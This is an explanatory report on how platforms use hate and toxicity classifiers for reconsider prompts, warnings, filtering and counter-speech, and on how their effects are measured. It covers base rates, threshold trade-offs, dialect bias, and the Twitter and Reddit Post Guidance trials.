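# Using content classifiers to reduce online hate: what prompts, warnings, counter-speech, filters and browser tools do, and how their effects are measured

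## What are these interventions, and what would count as an effect?

Social media platforms, news sites with comment sections, researchers and makers of browser extensions use content classifiers, which are programs that score how likely a piece of text is to be hateful or toxic. When the score is high, the site may ask the writer to reconsider before posting, warn them afterwards, hide the post from readers or take it down. Sometimes a person or an automated account replies. The people who run these interventions want less hate online, but that goal is hard to define because the classifiers mostly detect something broader than hate, and because "less" can refer to at least five different quantities.

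### Hate speech and toxic content

Hate speech has no agreed definition in international law. The working definition in the United Nations' *Understanding hate speech* covers any communication that "attacks or uses pejorative or discriminatory language" about a person or group because of their religion, ethnicity, gender or another identity factor. This is wider than the incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence that human rights law prohibits. The definition excludes attacks on states, public officials, religious leaders or tenets of faith, so it covers a sneer at a religion's followers but not at its doctrine.

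Platforms write their own rules and revise them over time. In *Would it stay up?*, Karg collected 29 versions of nine platforms' rules from 2022 to 2026 and had an AI model apply each version to the same test statements. Under Snapchat's short rule, the model judged that a statement that only criticised immigration policy should be removed. Karg counts this as the model's mistake, but one the rule makes likely because its wording does little to distinguish criticism of a policy from an attack on people.

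Toxic content (many researchers say "offensive") is rude, insulting or threatening text, whoever it is aimed at. Researchers most often detect it with Perspective API, a free scoring service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* counts a comment as toxic, whether or not it targets a group, if it is rude or unreasonable enough that other people would probably leave the conversation.

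A post can easily be toxic without being hate speech. *Testing Hypotheses from the Social Approval Theory of Online Hate* (2025), a study of the platform Parler, gives the example of a message calling one named person a "lyin POS". A toxicity classifier scored it 0.84 out of 1, but it is an insult that doesn't attack anyone for their ethnicity or religion.

Conversely, text can be hateful without being rude. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) cites a sentence from a test dataset which claims, in the tone of a statistics lecture, that a person's worth correlates with the amount of melanin in their skin. The sentence is obviously racist, though it contains no slur, swear word or named group. Although toxicity is defined as a wider category that includes hate speech, software trained to detect rudeness can miss hate that is politely worded.

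Some evidence suggests that people call something hateful more for its content than for its tone. *Beyond Hate* (2026) separated uncivil tone from intolerant content in a well-known collection of hateful memes. Equating "hateful" with "intolerant" reproduced the collection's own labels 89% of the time, and also requiring rudeness made the match slightly worse. The result comes from one set of memes and may not hold for text posts, but it fits the melanin example, where the hate is in the content and the tone is often incidental.

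Most of the experiments measure toxic or offensive text rather than hate speech specifically. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) reviewed 241 papers that use or examine Perspective API. They found that researchers repeatedly posed a question about hate speech, answered it with a toxicity score and never mentioned the difference between the two. A trial that reports fewer offensive replies may therefore have reduced swearing between football fans without reducing ethnic hatred.

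### From text to score to action

A classifier learns from text that people have labelled. Perspective API, for example, scores text from 0 to 1 for toxicity and, on request, for narrower attributes such as insult, threat and identity attack. Identity attack is the closest of these to hate speech, but most researchers use only the toxicity score.

As Hartmann and colleagues explain, Jigsaw scaled its scores against data that was half toxic and half harmless, a mix that no real comment section has. A score of 0.8 therefore doesn't mean that four in five posts with that score on a given site are toxic. It also doesn't measure how severe a post is. Scores can also be systematically wrong. In Jigsaw's own early tests, the sentence "I am a gay man" was rated toxic merely because it named an identity.

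The system acts when a comment's score is at or above a threshold that someone has chosen. Coral Project's *Toxic Comments* gives a default threshold of 0.8 for Talk, a comment program for news sites. Suppose a reader writes a comment that scores 0.86. The program warns the reader that the comment may be toxic and offers a chance to change it. If the new version scores 0.74, it appears on the page as usual, but if it scores 0.83, the program holds it for a human moderator to decide.

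A lower threshold catches more bad posts but also flags more innocent ones, so researchers must judge where to set it. Their choices differ, sometimes within one experiment. On the neighbourhood platform Nextdoor, Grüning and Katsaros (2026), in *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior*, studied a filter that hid posts scoring 0.70 or more, but they counted newly written posts as offensive from 0.60. Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Toxic Talk*, invited Reddit users to talk to a chatbot if a human moderator had removed a comment of theirs scoring at least 0.7, or if software had removed one scoring at least 0.85. Afterwards they counted any comment scoring 0.5 or more as toxic. "Toxic" therefore covers a wider range of text in some studies than in others, even when the same tool did the scoring. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and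 Transition Period*, the service will close after 31 December 2026, and nobody will then be able to rerun the scores.

### Before posting, after posting, before reading

The interventions differ most usefully in when they act, because the timing largely decides whose behaviour they could change.

| Moment | Intervention | What the author notices | Who can deploy it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before posting | Reconsider prompt | A message, while the post is still private | Platform or comment software; a browser extension, for its own user |
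| After posting | Warning | A message that a penalty may follow | Platform, community moderators, outside accounts |
| After posting | Removal | The post disappears, usually with a notice | Platform, community moderators |
| After posting | Counter-speech | A reply or message that opposes the hate | Anyone with an account; advertisers |
| Before reading | Filtering or demotion | Usually nothing | Platform; a browser extension, for its own user |

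Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico (2021) tested Twitter's version of the reconsider prompt in *Reconsidering Tweets*. The prompt appeared when someone pressed "Reply" to send a message that scored above the threshold. It displayed the text again and let the writer edit it, delete it or send it unchanged. The designers intended it for people in a "hot state" who would regret the message an hour later.

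Interventions made after a comment is posted are harder to sort into categories. On ChangeMyView, a Reddit community for civil argument, moderators who remove a comment usually also reply in public with the rule it broke and instructions for an appeal. A third removal within six months brings a ban. Removal there is also a warning, so when an experiment finds an effect, it is hard to tell whether the removal or the warning caused it.

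Counter-speech is an even looser category. *A Taxonomy of Response Strategies to Toxic Online Content* (Schirch, Radivojevic and Buerger, 2025) lists 25 ways of responding, from jokes to legal evidence, and sorts their aims by audience. Some people reply to change the person who posted the hate. Others want to comfort the targets, or to show silent readers that the hateful view is not the common one. A reply that doesn't change the poster can still succeed with the targets or readers. Platforms can try to increase counter-speech with a counter-speech prompt, a design feature that nudges or helps bystanders to reply.

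Filtering leaves a post on the platform but keeps readers from seeing it. In the later of Nextdoor's two trials, the system scored each post almost as soon as it was created, hid high-scoring posts from the newsfeed and suppressed notifications about them. Demotion is a milder form of filtering that keeps the post in the feed but moves it lower.

Only the platform can do all of this, and it can also randomly assign users to different interventions. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues, 2026) describes research partnerships with platforms as rare and highly selective, and surveys how outside researchers can work without them. Researchers can recruit a community's moderators, but this is slow. Foote and colleagues wrote to the moderators of 58 Reddit communities and ended up with seven. Researchers can also run automated accounts that send replies, or buy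 advertising. In the trial behind *Celebrity messages reduce online hate and limit its spread* (2026), Nigerian singers and actors appeared in promoted posts and asked viewers to stop posting hate towards other ethnic groups.

Or they can write a browser extension, which changes what its user sees on a site. When an extension hides a hateful post, the author never knows, and every other reader still sees it. Newer open platforms such as Bluesky loosen these limits somewhat by letting outsiders build their own feeds and moderation services.

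### Five meanings of "less hate"

An intervention might change any of the following:

1. what happens to the flagged post itself (the author edits it, deletes it or sends it anyway);
2. what its author writes in the following days or months;
3. what other readers see;
4. what the targets of hate experience;
5. how much hate the platform carries in total.

People often treat evidence of one of these effects as evidence of another, but the results can differ. The stronger of the two Nextdoor filters cut views of offensive posts by 95% (the third line), but Grüning and Katsaros found no detectable change in how often people wrote offensive posts and comments (the second line).

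None of the five lines covers what people tell an interviewer or a chatbot. Many participants in the Reddit experiment reflected on their conduct and some promised to do better, yet over the four weeks after the removal their toxicity did not differ significantly from that of a control group. View counts have the same weakness. Schirch and colleagues point out that a reply can collect many views because it amused or infuriated people, and that the count doesn't measure whether anyone's attitude or behaviour changed. They would prefer researchers to check whether commenters delete the comment or post more of the same, and to ask targets whether the replies helped them, but few have done so.

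The platform total is the most ambitious of the five. If the people who receive a prompt write a tenth of all offensive posts, and the prompt cuts their offensive posts by 6%, the total falls by 0.6%, before any spillover onto people who never saw a prompt. The total can also fall because an intervention annoys people so much that they leave, which reduces posts of every kind. Careful experimenters therefore count all posts as well as offensive ones.

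### Compared with what?

Comparing what authors wrote before and after an intervention, the obvious way to measure its effect on them, nearly always makes the intervention look effective.

Someone who averages two offensive posts a week may write none in some weeks and six in others. A system that selects people just after they post something offensive will tend to select this person in a six-post week. The next week's count will probably be closer to two, so offensive posts would fall by about two thirds even without an intervention.

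Statisticians call this regression to the mean: after an unusually extreme measurement, the next one tends to be closer to the average. Doctors often see it, because patients come to them when they feel worst. In one example, two groups of drinkers received different kinds of counselling, and both groups improved. Kypri (2020), in *Interpretation of within-group change in randomised trials*, criticised the inference that both kinds of counselling had worked. Both groups might have improved without any counselling. Studies that compare two warning messages have the same problem if they don't include a group that sees no message.

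Srinivasan, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues (2019) found in *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy* that people on ChangeMyView swore less after moderators removed one of their comments. The researchers suspected that some commenters had reached "maximum anger" when they wrote the removed comment, in which case their swearing might have fallen without the removal. Rule-breaking had been rising beforehand, as one would expect if moderators were catching people at a peak.

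To separate the effect of removal from that of cooling off, they used the fact that moderators are often slow. They took people who had commented both before and after their offending comment was removed, and paired each with someone who had also broken a rule but whose comment was still up after the same delay. In this comparison, removal reduced rule-breaking in the next comment, but the drop in swearing was no longer statistically significant.

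A randomised trial deals with the problem more directly by using chance to decide who gets the intervention (the treatment group) and who does not (the control group). The Twitter experiment assigned users to a group when they first wrote a reply that qualified for the prompt, so members of both groups had just written something offensive, but only the treatment group saw the prompt. Any cooling-off would therefore happen in both groups. With 219,052 users, the groups should also have very nearly the same average temperament.

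That balance belongs to the groups as chance drew them, and it is easy to spoil. Here is an invented example. A researcher picks 2,000 people who have posted offensive content and sends a warning to 1,000 of them at random. Only 400 open it. A month later the counts are these:

| Group | People | Offensive posts per person | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning sent, opened | 400 | 3 | 1,200 |
| Warning sent, not opened | 600 | 6 | 3,600 |
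| No warning sent | 1,000 | 5 | 5,000 |

The intention-to-treat effect compares everyone assigned to the warning, whether or not they opened it, with everyone assigned to none. The treatment group wrote 4,800 posts, or 4.8 per person, against 5 per person in the control group, so the warning reduced posts by 0.2 per person, or 4%. Comparing only the people who read the warning with the control group gives a 40% reduction, from five posts to three, but people who open a message from a stranger about their behaviour are probably milder to begin with.

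If an unopened warning changes nothing, the whole difference of 200 posts comes from the 400 readers, who wrote an average of 3 posts each instead of 3.5. The warning therefore reduced posting by half a post per reader. The earlier comparison put the reduction at two posts per reader, which is four times too high. McCoy (2017), in *Understanding the Intention-to-treat Principle in Randomized Controlled Trials*, gives the general rule that everyone should be analysed in the group to which they were randomly assigned, whatever treatment they received.

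According to *Intention‐to‐treat analyses and missing outcome data*, researchers must also measure the outcome for everyone they randomised. This requirement is harder to meet online, where people delete their accounts, get suspended or stop visiting, and an intervention can itself drive them away. Srinivasan and colleagues, whose study was not randomised, could follow only people who kept commenting on ChangeMyView. Members whose comments moderators had removed left the community somewhat more often than others did. If those who left had reacted worst to the removal, studying only those who stayed would understate its negative effects.

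## How often does the classifier flag the wrong post?

Suppose a site receives 100,000 posts in a day and 0.5% of them, or 500, are hateful. Its classifier has a recall of 80%, so it flags 400 of them. It also flags 1% of the 99,500 harmless posts, or 995. Of the 1,395 flagged posts, only 400 are hateful, so the precision is about 29%.

The same classifier would have much higher precision on a test set with a larger share of hateful posts. Researchers often build test sets this way because a random sample would contain hardly any hateful posts. If half of 100,000 test posts were hateful, the classifier would flag 40,000 hateful posts and 500 harmless ones, a precision of almost 99%.

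Moving the threshold exchanges one kind of error for another. These invented figures continue the example:

| Threshold | Hateful posts flagged (of 500) | Harmless posts flagged (of 99,500) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 250 | 199 | 56% |
| Middle | 400 | 995 | 29% |
| Low | 475 | 4,975 | 9% |

Lowering the threshold from high to middle catches 150 more hateful posts and wrongly flags about five more harmless posts for each one caught. Lowering it again, from middle to low, catches only 75 more hateful posts and wrongly flags 53 more harmless posts for each. To reach 90% precision while keeping the 80% recall, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one in 2,200 harmless posts.

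### A day on Twitter

To find out how well classifiers work on real posts, someone has to label a random sample by hand, which is tedious when almost all the posts are harmless. For *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) randomly sampled tweets from a single day in September 2022, taking 20,000 for each of eight languages and four English-speaking countries. Three people labelled each tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral.

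On average, 0.7% of the tweets were hateful, including attacks on political groups, such as calling the Greens vermin. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) took a larger sample from the same day and counted only attacks covered by Twitter's own policy, which applied to groups defined by traits such as ethnicity, religion and gender. They found that 0.29% of tweets were hateful. At that rate, only 19% of the posts flagged by the classifier in the opening example would be hateful.

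Both studies scored classifiers by average precision, which is roughly the precision averaged over every threshold from strict to lenient. A perfect classifier scores 100%, and one that scores posts at random gets about the percentage of posts that are hateful, which is less than 1% in most of these samples. In HateDay, the average score across models, languages and countries was 9.4% on the real tweets, compared with 40% on academic datasets and 87% on HateCheck, a collection of sentences that test known difficulties.

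The next table gives the average precision of Perspective API's identity attack score, which was the best or nearly the best option in every language:

| Language | Academic datasets | Real tweets, political hate included | Real tweets, Twitter's definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 18.7% | 10.2% | 8% |
| English | 58.9% | 10.1% | 11% |
| French | 40.1% | 37.7% | 31% |
| German | 53.6% | 18.8% | 12% |
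| Indonesian | 65.5% | 11.1% | 8% |
| Portuguese | 30.9% | 14.5% | 21% |
| Spanish | 50.9% | 34.1% | 28% |
| Turkish (not officially supported) | 31.4% | 6.5% | 2% |

English does surprisingly badly, given that it has the most labelled data. HateDay found no significant link between the amount of data and performance. Performance did correlate (0.76) with how well the groups covered by a language's datasets matched the groups people actually attacked. Much of the hate in English was political, which the datasets mostly neglect. In India, where the match was better, Perspective API reached 43%. All these figures are based on few hateful tweets, from 430 in the Indian sample down to 31 in the Kenyan one, so small differences mean little.

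The most common mistake was to label offensive posts as hateful. In the 2026 study, 38% of the tweets in the top 0.5% of hate scores were offensive but not hateful. Flagging these tweets is an error if the site tells people they have written hate speech, but not if it aims to reduce toxic content of any kind. Precision would be higher under the broader aim, because toxic posts are more common than hateful ones.

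Although no threshold gave both good precision and good recall, the scores were useful for sorting tweets. About half of the hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% of scores, so a moderator who starts at the top of the list will find hate much faster than one who reads at random. But the HateDay researchers estimated that to catch more than 80% of the hate, people would have to review at least 10% of all tweets, which for English means 5.1 million a day.

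Moderators can save effort by starting with high-scoring posts that are already getting attention. Tonneau and colleagues simulated this approach with three moderators reading each tweet. They estimated that preventing 80% of the engagement with hateful English tweets would cost about 1.3% of Twitter's annual revenue. The moderators Twitter reported having could prevent only 24.5% of the engagement with hateful tweets, on average across six languages.

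### Models that read the rules

Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can apply a site's written policy, so moderators can change the rules without retraining the model. According to MediaPost's *Meta To Use LLMs For Majority Of Content, Ad Review* (2026), Meta is reportedly moving more of its human review requests to these models by the end of the year.

The small language models in HateDay did worse than Perspective API, but they are from 2024 and long outdated. In the 2026 study, researchers gave GPT-5.1 a definition of hate speech and told it not to flag posts that were merely offensive or political. It caught a large share of the hate, but only by flagging so many other tweets that its precision was very low.

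Stronger models have come out since and may well do better, but the rarity of hateful posts makes false flags a problem for them too. If 0.29% of posts are hateful and a model catches 80% of them, it can wrongly flag no more than one in 430 harmless posts if at least half of its flags are to be right. The labels are also unreliable. The people who sorted these tweets into hateful, offensive and neutral agreed only moderately, so some of a model's "errors" are posts about which reasonable people differ.

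A written policy doesn't settle many such cases. In *Why Policy Prompts Are Not Enough*, Badhe and Tiwari (2026) gave three language models a hate speech policy and a set of posts from Twitter and Gab. Among posts that mentioned a protected group but weren't hateful (some were offensive), the models wrongly labelled between 41% and 55% as hate speech.

The researchers then had another model analyze the mistakes on 480 labelled examples and write roughly ten short rules to go with the policy. Each rule includes its exceptions, and the classifier has to check them before it looks for a violation. This reduced wrong labels to between 17% and 34%, depending on the models.

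The improvement was uneven. In the best pairing of models, wrong labels on posts mentioning gay people fell from 9 out of 29 to none, but on posts mentioning Jews they fell only from 9 out of 11 to 7. On another dataset, the method increased false flags from 2 out of 27 posts to 5. The classifier's main error there had been missing implied hate, so more of the new rules were about catching it. Overall accuracy rose, but the method also led to wrong flags for some people who had mentioned a group without attacking it.

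Another idea is to show the model how moderators decided similar cases. Mazzoni and Failla (2026), in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, tried this with Jev and Laya, two systems that return a choice or a probability instead of written text. Jev generally became better at picking the rule a post broke and at telling harmful posts from harmless ones. With Laya, the past cases often only changed how many posts it flagged. Jev's confidence was sometimes a useful guide to which posts a human should check, but a confidence of 80% didn't reliably mean it was right 80% of the time.

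### Whose posts get flagged by mistake

Low precision is more than a nuisance because the mistakes affect some groups more than others. Hartmann and colleagues audited five commercial moderation services and found that they often relied on words such as "black" to predict hate speech, and flagged too many harmless posts about Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQIA+ people. Classifiers learn this pattern from their training data. If the word "Muslim" appears mostly in abusive examples, a classifier will treat the word itself as a sign of abuse.

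Dialect causes similar errors. The review *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes experiments from 2019 in which classifiers were up to twice as likely to label tweets as offensive if they were in African American English. Part of the problem came from the people who label training data, who called fewer of these tweets offensive when researchers told them which dialect a tweet was probably in. Giving labellers this information may be an easy way to reduce the problem, at least in new datasets.

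Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, found that the problem persists in toxic-bert, a widely used open model. On average, the model gave text in African American English 1.8 times the toxicity score of text in Standard American English, and 8.8 times the score for identity hate. We can't work out from these ratios how many posts a site would flag, because one score can be several times higher than another and still be far below the threshold for flagging. Ghimire puts more of the blame on that threshold, which a person chooses and which turns a difference in scores into a difference in treatment.

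Reclaimed slurs are even harder to classify, because the same word can express pride or contempt. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) compared the output of eight language models and Perspective API with the judgments of members of the affected communities, who had labelled 300 posts, each containing one of three slurs, as reclaimed or derogatory. Agreement was close to chance overall and mostly below it for the n-word. About 59% of the posts were reclaimed, so a program that always answered "reclaimed" would have done better than all but two of the systems, and those two surpassed it only after the researchers added definitions to the prompt. WildGuard, a safety model built to check conversations with chatbots, flagged every reclaimed use.

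The test was hard because the labellers were instructed to assume that the writer belonged to the group, which usually can't be inferred from the text alone. The definitions helped some models and made others worse. When Chance and Chang instructed Google's ShieldGemma to allow reclaimed language, its scores fell for reclaimed posts and, by about half as much, for derogatory ones. As a result, it wrongly flagged fewer people but became more likely to miss real abuse.

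Classifiers also flag posts that quote hate rather than express it. One high-scoring tweet in HateDay asked whether it was "the political scientist" who had called Ukrainians subhuman. People who describe the abuse they have received, or argue against it, often have to repeat it. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) cites marginalised users who reported that platforms had removed their posts about hate speech but left the hate speech up. Researchers who use such a classifier to measure results may count counter-speech as hate.

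Coded language produces the opposite error, in which the classifier misses a hateful post. CyberWell (2026), a nonprofit that tracks antisemitism, describes an Instagram video of a dancing Hitler captioned "- 6 million" with a juice box emoji, which stands for "Jews" because "juice" sounds similar. A classifier that relies on slurs or group names would miss this caption because it contains neither. Lowering the threshold is a poor way to catch such posts, since it also flags far more harmless ones.

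### What a wrong flag costs

The classifier in the opening example wrongly flags 995 posts a day. If the site responds with a reconsider prompt, each poster loses a few seconds dismissing a needless message and may feel insulted. A public warning is worse, because other people see the accusation and may never see an apology.

When a post is hidden, readers miss something they might have wanted to read, and the author usually doesn't find out and so can't complain. Removal is harsher, but it normally comes with a notice, which gives the author a reason to appeal. A wrongly hidden post may therefore stay hidden longer than a wrongly removed one stays down.

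Removals can also add up to a ban. A site might automatically remove every flagged post and ban people after three removals in six months. Someone who writes 100 harmless posts in that time, each with a 1% chance of a false flag, would have about an 8% chance of being banned. For someone whose dialect the classifier wrongly flags twice as often, at 2% per post, the chance would be about 32%, four times as high.

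One way to decide whether to act on a post is to compare the harm of acting wrongly, C, with the benefit of acting rightly, B. Acting is worthwhile if the probability that the post is hateful is higher than C / (B + C). Someone who thinks removing a harmless post does four times as much harm as removing a hateful one does good should remove only posts that are at least 80% likely to be hateful. If the same person thinks a needless prompt does a tenth as much harm as a well-placed one does good, a 9% chance is enough to justify a prompt. A flagged post in the opening example has a 29% chance of being hateful, which would justify a prompt but not removal. A site needs to estimate that chance from a labelled sample of its own posts, because a classifier's score isn't the same as that probability.

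Civil-liberties groups object to letting software make such decisions, or at least to letting it do so out of sight. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, for which York and McSherry wrote *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (2026), argued in 2020 that automated moderation should be transparent and easy to appeal, and silent filtering is neither. Tonneau and colleagues nevertheless suggest reducing a post's visibility to limit exposure without removing speech, though they want people rather than software to make the final decision.

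The objection also applies to prompts, though less strongly. People who are repeatedly told that their ordinary way of speaking may be offensive might delete an inoffensive post, rewrite it in more standard English or stop posting. They have nothing to appeal, because the platform has taken no formal action. The usual reply is that writers can disagree with the prompt and post anyway.

That is a good answer to the charge of censorship, but it doesn't address the unequal burden, since speakers of some dialects may have to respond to prompts twice as often as everyone else. A site can measure how serious this is by having people label a sample of the posts that triggered prompts, then counting how many harmless ones users deleted and which groups those users belonged to.

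## Does asking people to reconsider a post change what they write?

When Twitter tested its reconsider prompt in early 2021, several other companies had introduced similar prompts, but none had published detailed findings on whether they worked. Twitter's trial lasted six weeks and included 219,052 people. The treatment group sent 6.4% fewer offensive replies than the control group. The trial measured offensive text of any kind, so we don't know whether the prompt reduced hate speech.

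### How Twitter ran the trial

Only English-language replies to another person could trigger the prompt. A classifier estimated how likely each reply was to contain harmful content such as threats, sexual harassment or attacks on individuals. Nobody saw the prompt more than twice a day.

Two months before the trial, Katsaros and colleagues took a sample of replies that would have triggered the prompt and had five people label each one. Of the 1,929 replies that could be labeled, 95% were judged toxic by a majority. This precision is far higher than classifiers achieve for hate speech on real tweets. The check did not measure recall or how many of the replies attacked a group.

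Earlier versions of the prompt were less accurate. According to Twitter's *Tweeting with consideration*, the classifier had trouble telling offensive language from sarcasm and friendly banter, so some people were prompted to reconsider posts that weren't offensive.

The trial itself ran from 26 February to 8 April 2021. Chance put 109,501 people in the treatment group, who saw the prompt on their first qualifying reply and on later ones, and 109,551 in the control group. Twitter funded the research and employed all three researchers at the time. The averages per person were as follows:

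| Over the trial | Control group | Treatment group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive replies sent | 6.20 | 5.80 | −6.4% |
| All replies sent | 198.79 | 201.47 | +1.3% (not significant) |
| Tweets deleted after posting | 17.96 | 18.02 | +0.3% (not significant) |

The estimate is fairly imprecise, even with more than 100,000 people in each group, because a few people write a great many offensive replies. The standard error implies a true reduction of between about 4% and 9%.

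The total number of replies didn't fall, which counts against the worry that prompts make people talk less. Some people may still have gone quiet while others wrote more, which the total wouldn't show.

People didn't delete fewer tweets, though the researchers had also expected the prompt to reduce deletions by stopping people from posting things they later regretted. The average person deleted 18 tweets in six weeks, presumably for many reasons, so a small drop in regretted replies would be hard to see.

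### What people did with the prompt

People sent 69% of the prompted replies exactly as they had written them. They revised 22% and cancelled 9%. To find out what the revisions were like, the researchers compared the original and final versions of 100 revised replies. Applying those proportions to all revisions gives this rough picture:

| What the writer did | Out of 100 prompted replies |
|---|---|
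| Sent it as written | 69 |
| Cancelled it | 9 |
| Made it milder | 8 |
| Opened it for editing but changed nothing important | 5 |
| Only disguised a swear word, for example with asterisks | 4 |
| Changed it in some other way that left it equally offensive | 4 |
| Made it more offensive | 1 |

Of the revisions, 37% were milder, 18% merely disguised a swear word and 3% were worse. These categories involve some judgment, and all three researchers chose the same label for only 69 of the 100 replies. The disguised words also complicate measurement, because the classifier may no longer recognise them.

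A milder reply can still be offensive, so the researchers also had outside annotators read 1,113 revised replies without seeing the originals. The annotators judged 34% not offensive. The share that revision made inoffensive is probably a little lower, since about 5% of flagged replies were not offensive to begin with.

The prompt became less effective with repetition. People cancelled 11% of replies at their first prompt and fewer at each later one, and they increasingly sent their replies unchanged. The decline also appeared among people who received the same total number of prompts, which suggests that people got used to the message, and not just that later prompts only reached people who keep writing offensive replies.

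At their first prompt, people who went on to receive five or more cancelled 11% of replies, the same rate as people who only ever received one. Katsaros and colleagues concluded that even people who are routinely offensive may be open to reconsidering.

The comparison is unreliable because the prompt can affect which group a person ends up in, though the conclusion may still be right. If the first prompt persuades a habitual offender to stop, that person never reaches five prompts and looks like an occasional offender, which would make habitual offenders seem less responsive than they are. The bias could also go the other way if people cancel a reply, retype it and trigger another prompt.

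### Where the 6.4% came from

The prompt could reduce offensive replies by getting people to change the one they are writing or by leading them to write fewer later. Katsaros and colleagues argued that it did both, and called the second effect "a broader and sustained change in user behavior".

They based this on the number of people who kept writing replies that qualified for a prompt. Compared with the control group, 4.3% fewer people in the treatment group wrote a second such reply, and 12.9% fewer wrote a fifth. The figure given in the paper's discussion section for five or more replies is 20%, which Gizmodo repeated, but the paper's own table lists 9,450 people in the control group and 8,232 in the treatment group, a 12.9% difference.

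These numbers include replies that people drafted but never sent, so the fall does reflect a change in what people set out to write. We can estimate how much each effect contributed:

1. People in the treatment group drafted an average of 1.94 qualifying replies each. They cancelled 9% of them and turned about 7% into something inoffensive. That is 16% of 1.94, or about 0.31 fewer offensive replies per person.
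2. People in the control group drafted 2.06 qualifying replies each, so the treatment group made 0.12 fewer attempts.
3. Together these come to 0.43, close to the measured difference of 0.40.

This estimate is rough, partly because it combines the annotators' judgments with the classifier's, but it suggests that nearly three quarters of the effect happened at the prompt itself.

The same figures cast some doubt on a broader change in behavior. People in the control group sent 6.20 offensive replies each, but only 2.06 of their replies qualified for a prompt, probably in part because of the limit of two prompts a day. That leaves about 4.1 offensive replies per person that would not have triggered a prompt. For the treatment group, subtracting the prompted replies that stayed offensive from the total of 5.80 leaves about 4.2. If people had become more restrained in general, this number should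 also have been lower in the treatment group.

Even the 0.12 fewer attempts may come mostly from avoided arguments rather than from restraint. Someone who cancels an insult may avoid the argument that would have followed, and with it the further insults they would have written. Consistent with this, when people outside the trial answered a prompted reply, 2.9% of their answers were offensive if the reply's writer was in the treatment group, compared with 3.1% if the writer was in the control group.

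Twitter also showed the prompts throughout the trial, so we can't tell from the results whether people would have gone back to their old habits once the prompts stopped.

### Why an edit rate is not an effect

Companies often report how many people change or abandon a post after seeing a prompt. When Twitter launched its prompt in May 2021, MPR News' *Want to send a mean tweet?* (2021) reported that 34% of people revised their reply or didn't send it. Twitter later gave figures of over 30% for English speakers in the United States and around 47% for Portuguese speakers in Brazil.

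The trial shows that the share of prompted replies people revise or cancel can be a misleading measure of a prompt's effect. People revised or cancelled 31% of prompted replies, but only about 16% were cancelled or became inoffensive. Since most offensive replies never triggered a prompt, this removed only about 5% of all the offensive replies these people would have sent. Most of the remaining reduction came from people trying to send fewer offensive replies.

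Edit rates also depend on which posts the classifier flags. If a site lowered its threshold, it could prompt many people who had written something harmless, and its edit rate could rise as they nervously reworded their posts. The gap between Brazil and the United States could equally mean that Brazilians were more willing to reconsider or that the Portuguese classifier flagged milder replies, which are easier to fix.

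If the prompt appears while someone is still typing, its effect is also harder to measure, because people often rewrite their drafts unprompted. Only a control group can show how many would have done so anyway. Twitter's prompt largely avoided this problem by appearing after the person had pressed "Reply", when the reply would otherwise have been posted unchanged.

MPR News also reported a more useful figure from Twitter, that people wrote about 11% fewer offensive replies after their first prompt. The trial's counts match this. After each person's first qualifying reply, the control group drafted about 116,600 further qualifying replies and the treatment group about 103,500, which is 11% fewer. This reduction is larger than 6.4%, but it covers only replies that qualified for a prompt, not the other offensive replies people sent.

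In *Kicking Off National Bullying Prevention Month With New Anti-Bullying Features*, Instagram reported a "meaningful decrease in negative interactions" within a year of introducing its comment and caption warnings worldwide. It gave no number or control group, so it's impossible to know how much of the decrease came from the warnings rather than other changes on Instagram that year.

Instagram's message also combines a request to reconsider with a warning. At first, people who repeatedly tried to post offensive comments saw a stronger version, which reminded them of the rules and said that Instagram might remove or hide the comment. According to Meta's *Protecting Our Community from Abuse on Instagram* (2021), the company then began showing this version on the first attempt. People who backed down may have done so because they reflected or because they feared a penalty. To tell which, Instagram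 would have to randomly assign people to one of the two versions.

### Telling people what to fix

Twitter's prompt asked people to reconsider a post without telling them what was wrong with it. Reddit's Post Guidance is more specific. Moderators write rules that check a post as its author types, and each rule can show a message, block the post until the author fixes it, or both. In the AskReddit community, for example, a rule can require every title to end with a question mark.

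Post Guidance's rules search for keywords and text patterns and don't use a toxicity classifier. Many cover things like formatting or banned topics. A trial of Post Guidance is therefore useful evidence about how people respond to messages as they write, but it doesn't measure hate or toxicity.

Horta Ribeiro, West and colleagues (2024), in *Post Guidance for Online Communities*, randomised 97,616 people who had started writing a post in one of 33 Reddit communities. They followed each person for 28 days and counted these posts:

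| | Without Post Guidance | With Post Guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Started | 85,421 | 80,593 |
| Submitted | 53,500 | 46,522 |
| Stayed up | 23,268 | 24,527 |

People with Post Guidance submitted 13% fewer posts but had 5% to 6% more posts stay up. The margin of error for that increase runs from almost zero to 11%. Reddit's automatic moderation program removed 35% fewer posts from them, and other users reported their posts 9% less often.

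But human moderators removed about as much as before. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues suspected that two effects had cancelled out. Some people may have given up on posts that broke the rules, while others may have changed a few words to get past the automatic checks and left the real problem for a moderator to find.

To test this, the researchers looked only at people who had submitted a post, and found that moderators removed 17.7% more posts from those with Post Guidance. This fits the theory, but the comparison isn't properly randomised, because Post Guidance had already discouraged some people from submitting anything. Those who persisted may have been more stubborn, or more attached to a post that broke the rules.

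Posts written with Post Guidance also received 36% more upvotes. This may overstate the benefit of giving everyone the feature, because these posts were competing for attention with posts written without it. People with Post Guidance weren't any more active in the community afterwards, although the researchers had hoped they would be.

The communities had volunteered or accepted an invitation, and Reddit employees helped moderators learn the tool and sometimes improve their rules. The increase in posts that stayed up was largest in communities that had many rules or already relied heavily on automatic moderation. The increase would probably be smaller in a community that turns the feature on and hastily writes a couple of rules.

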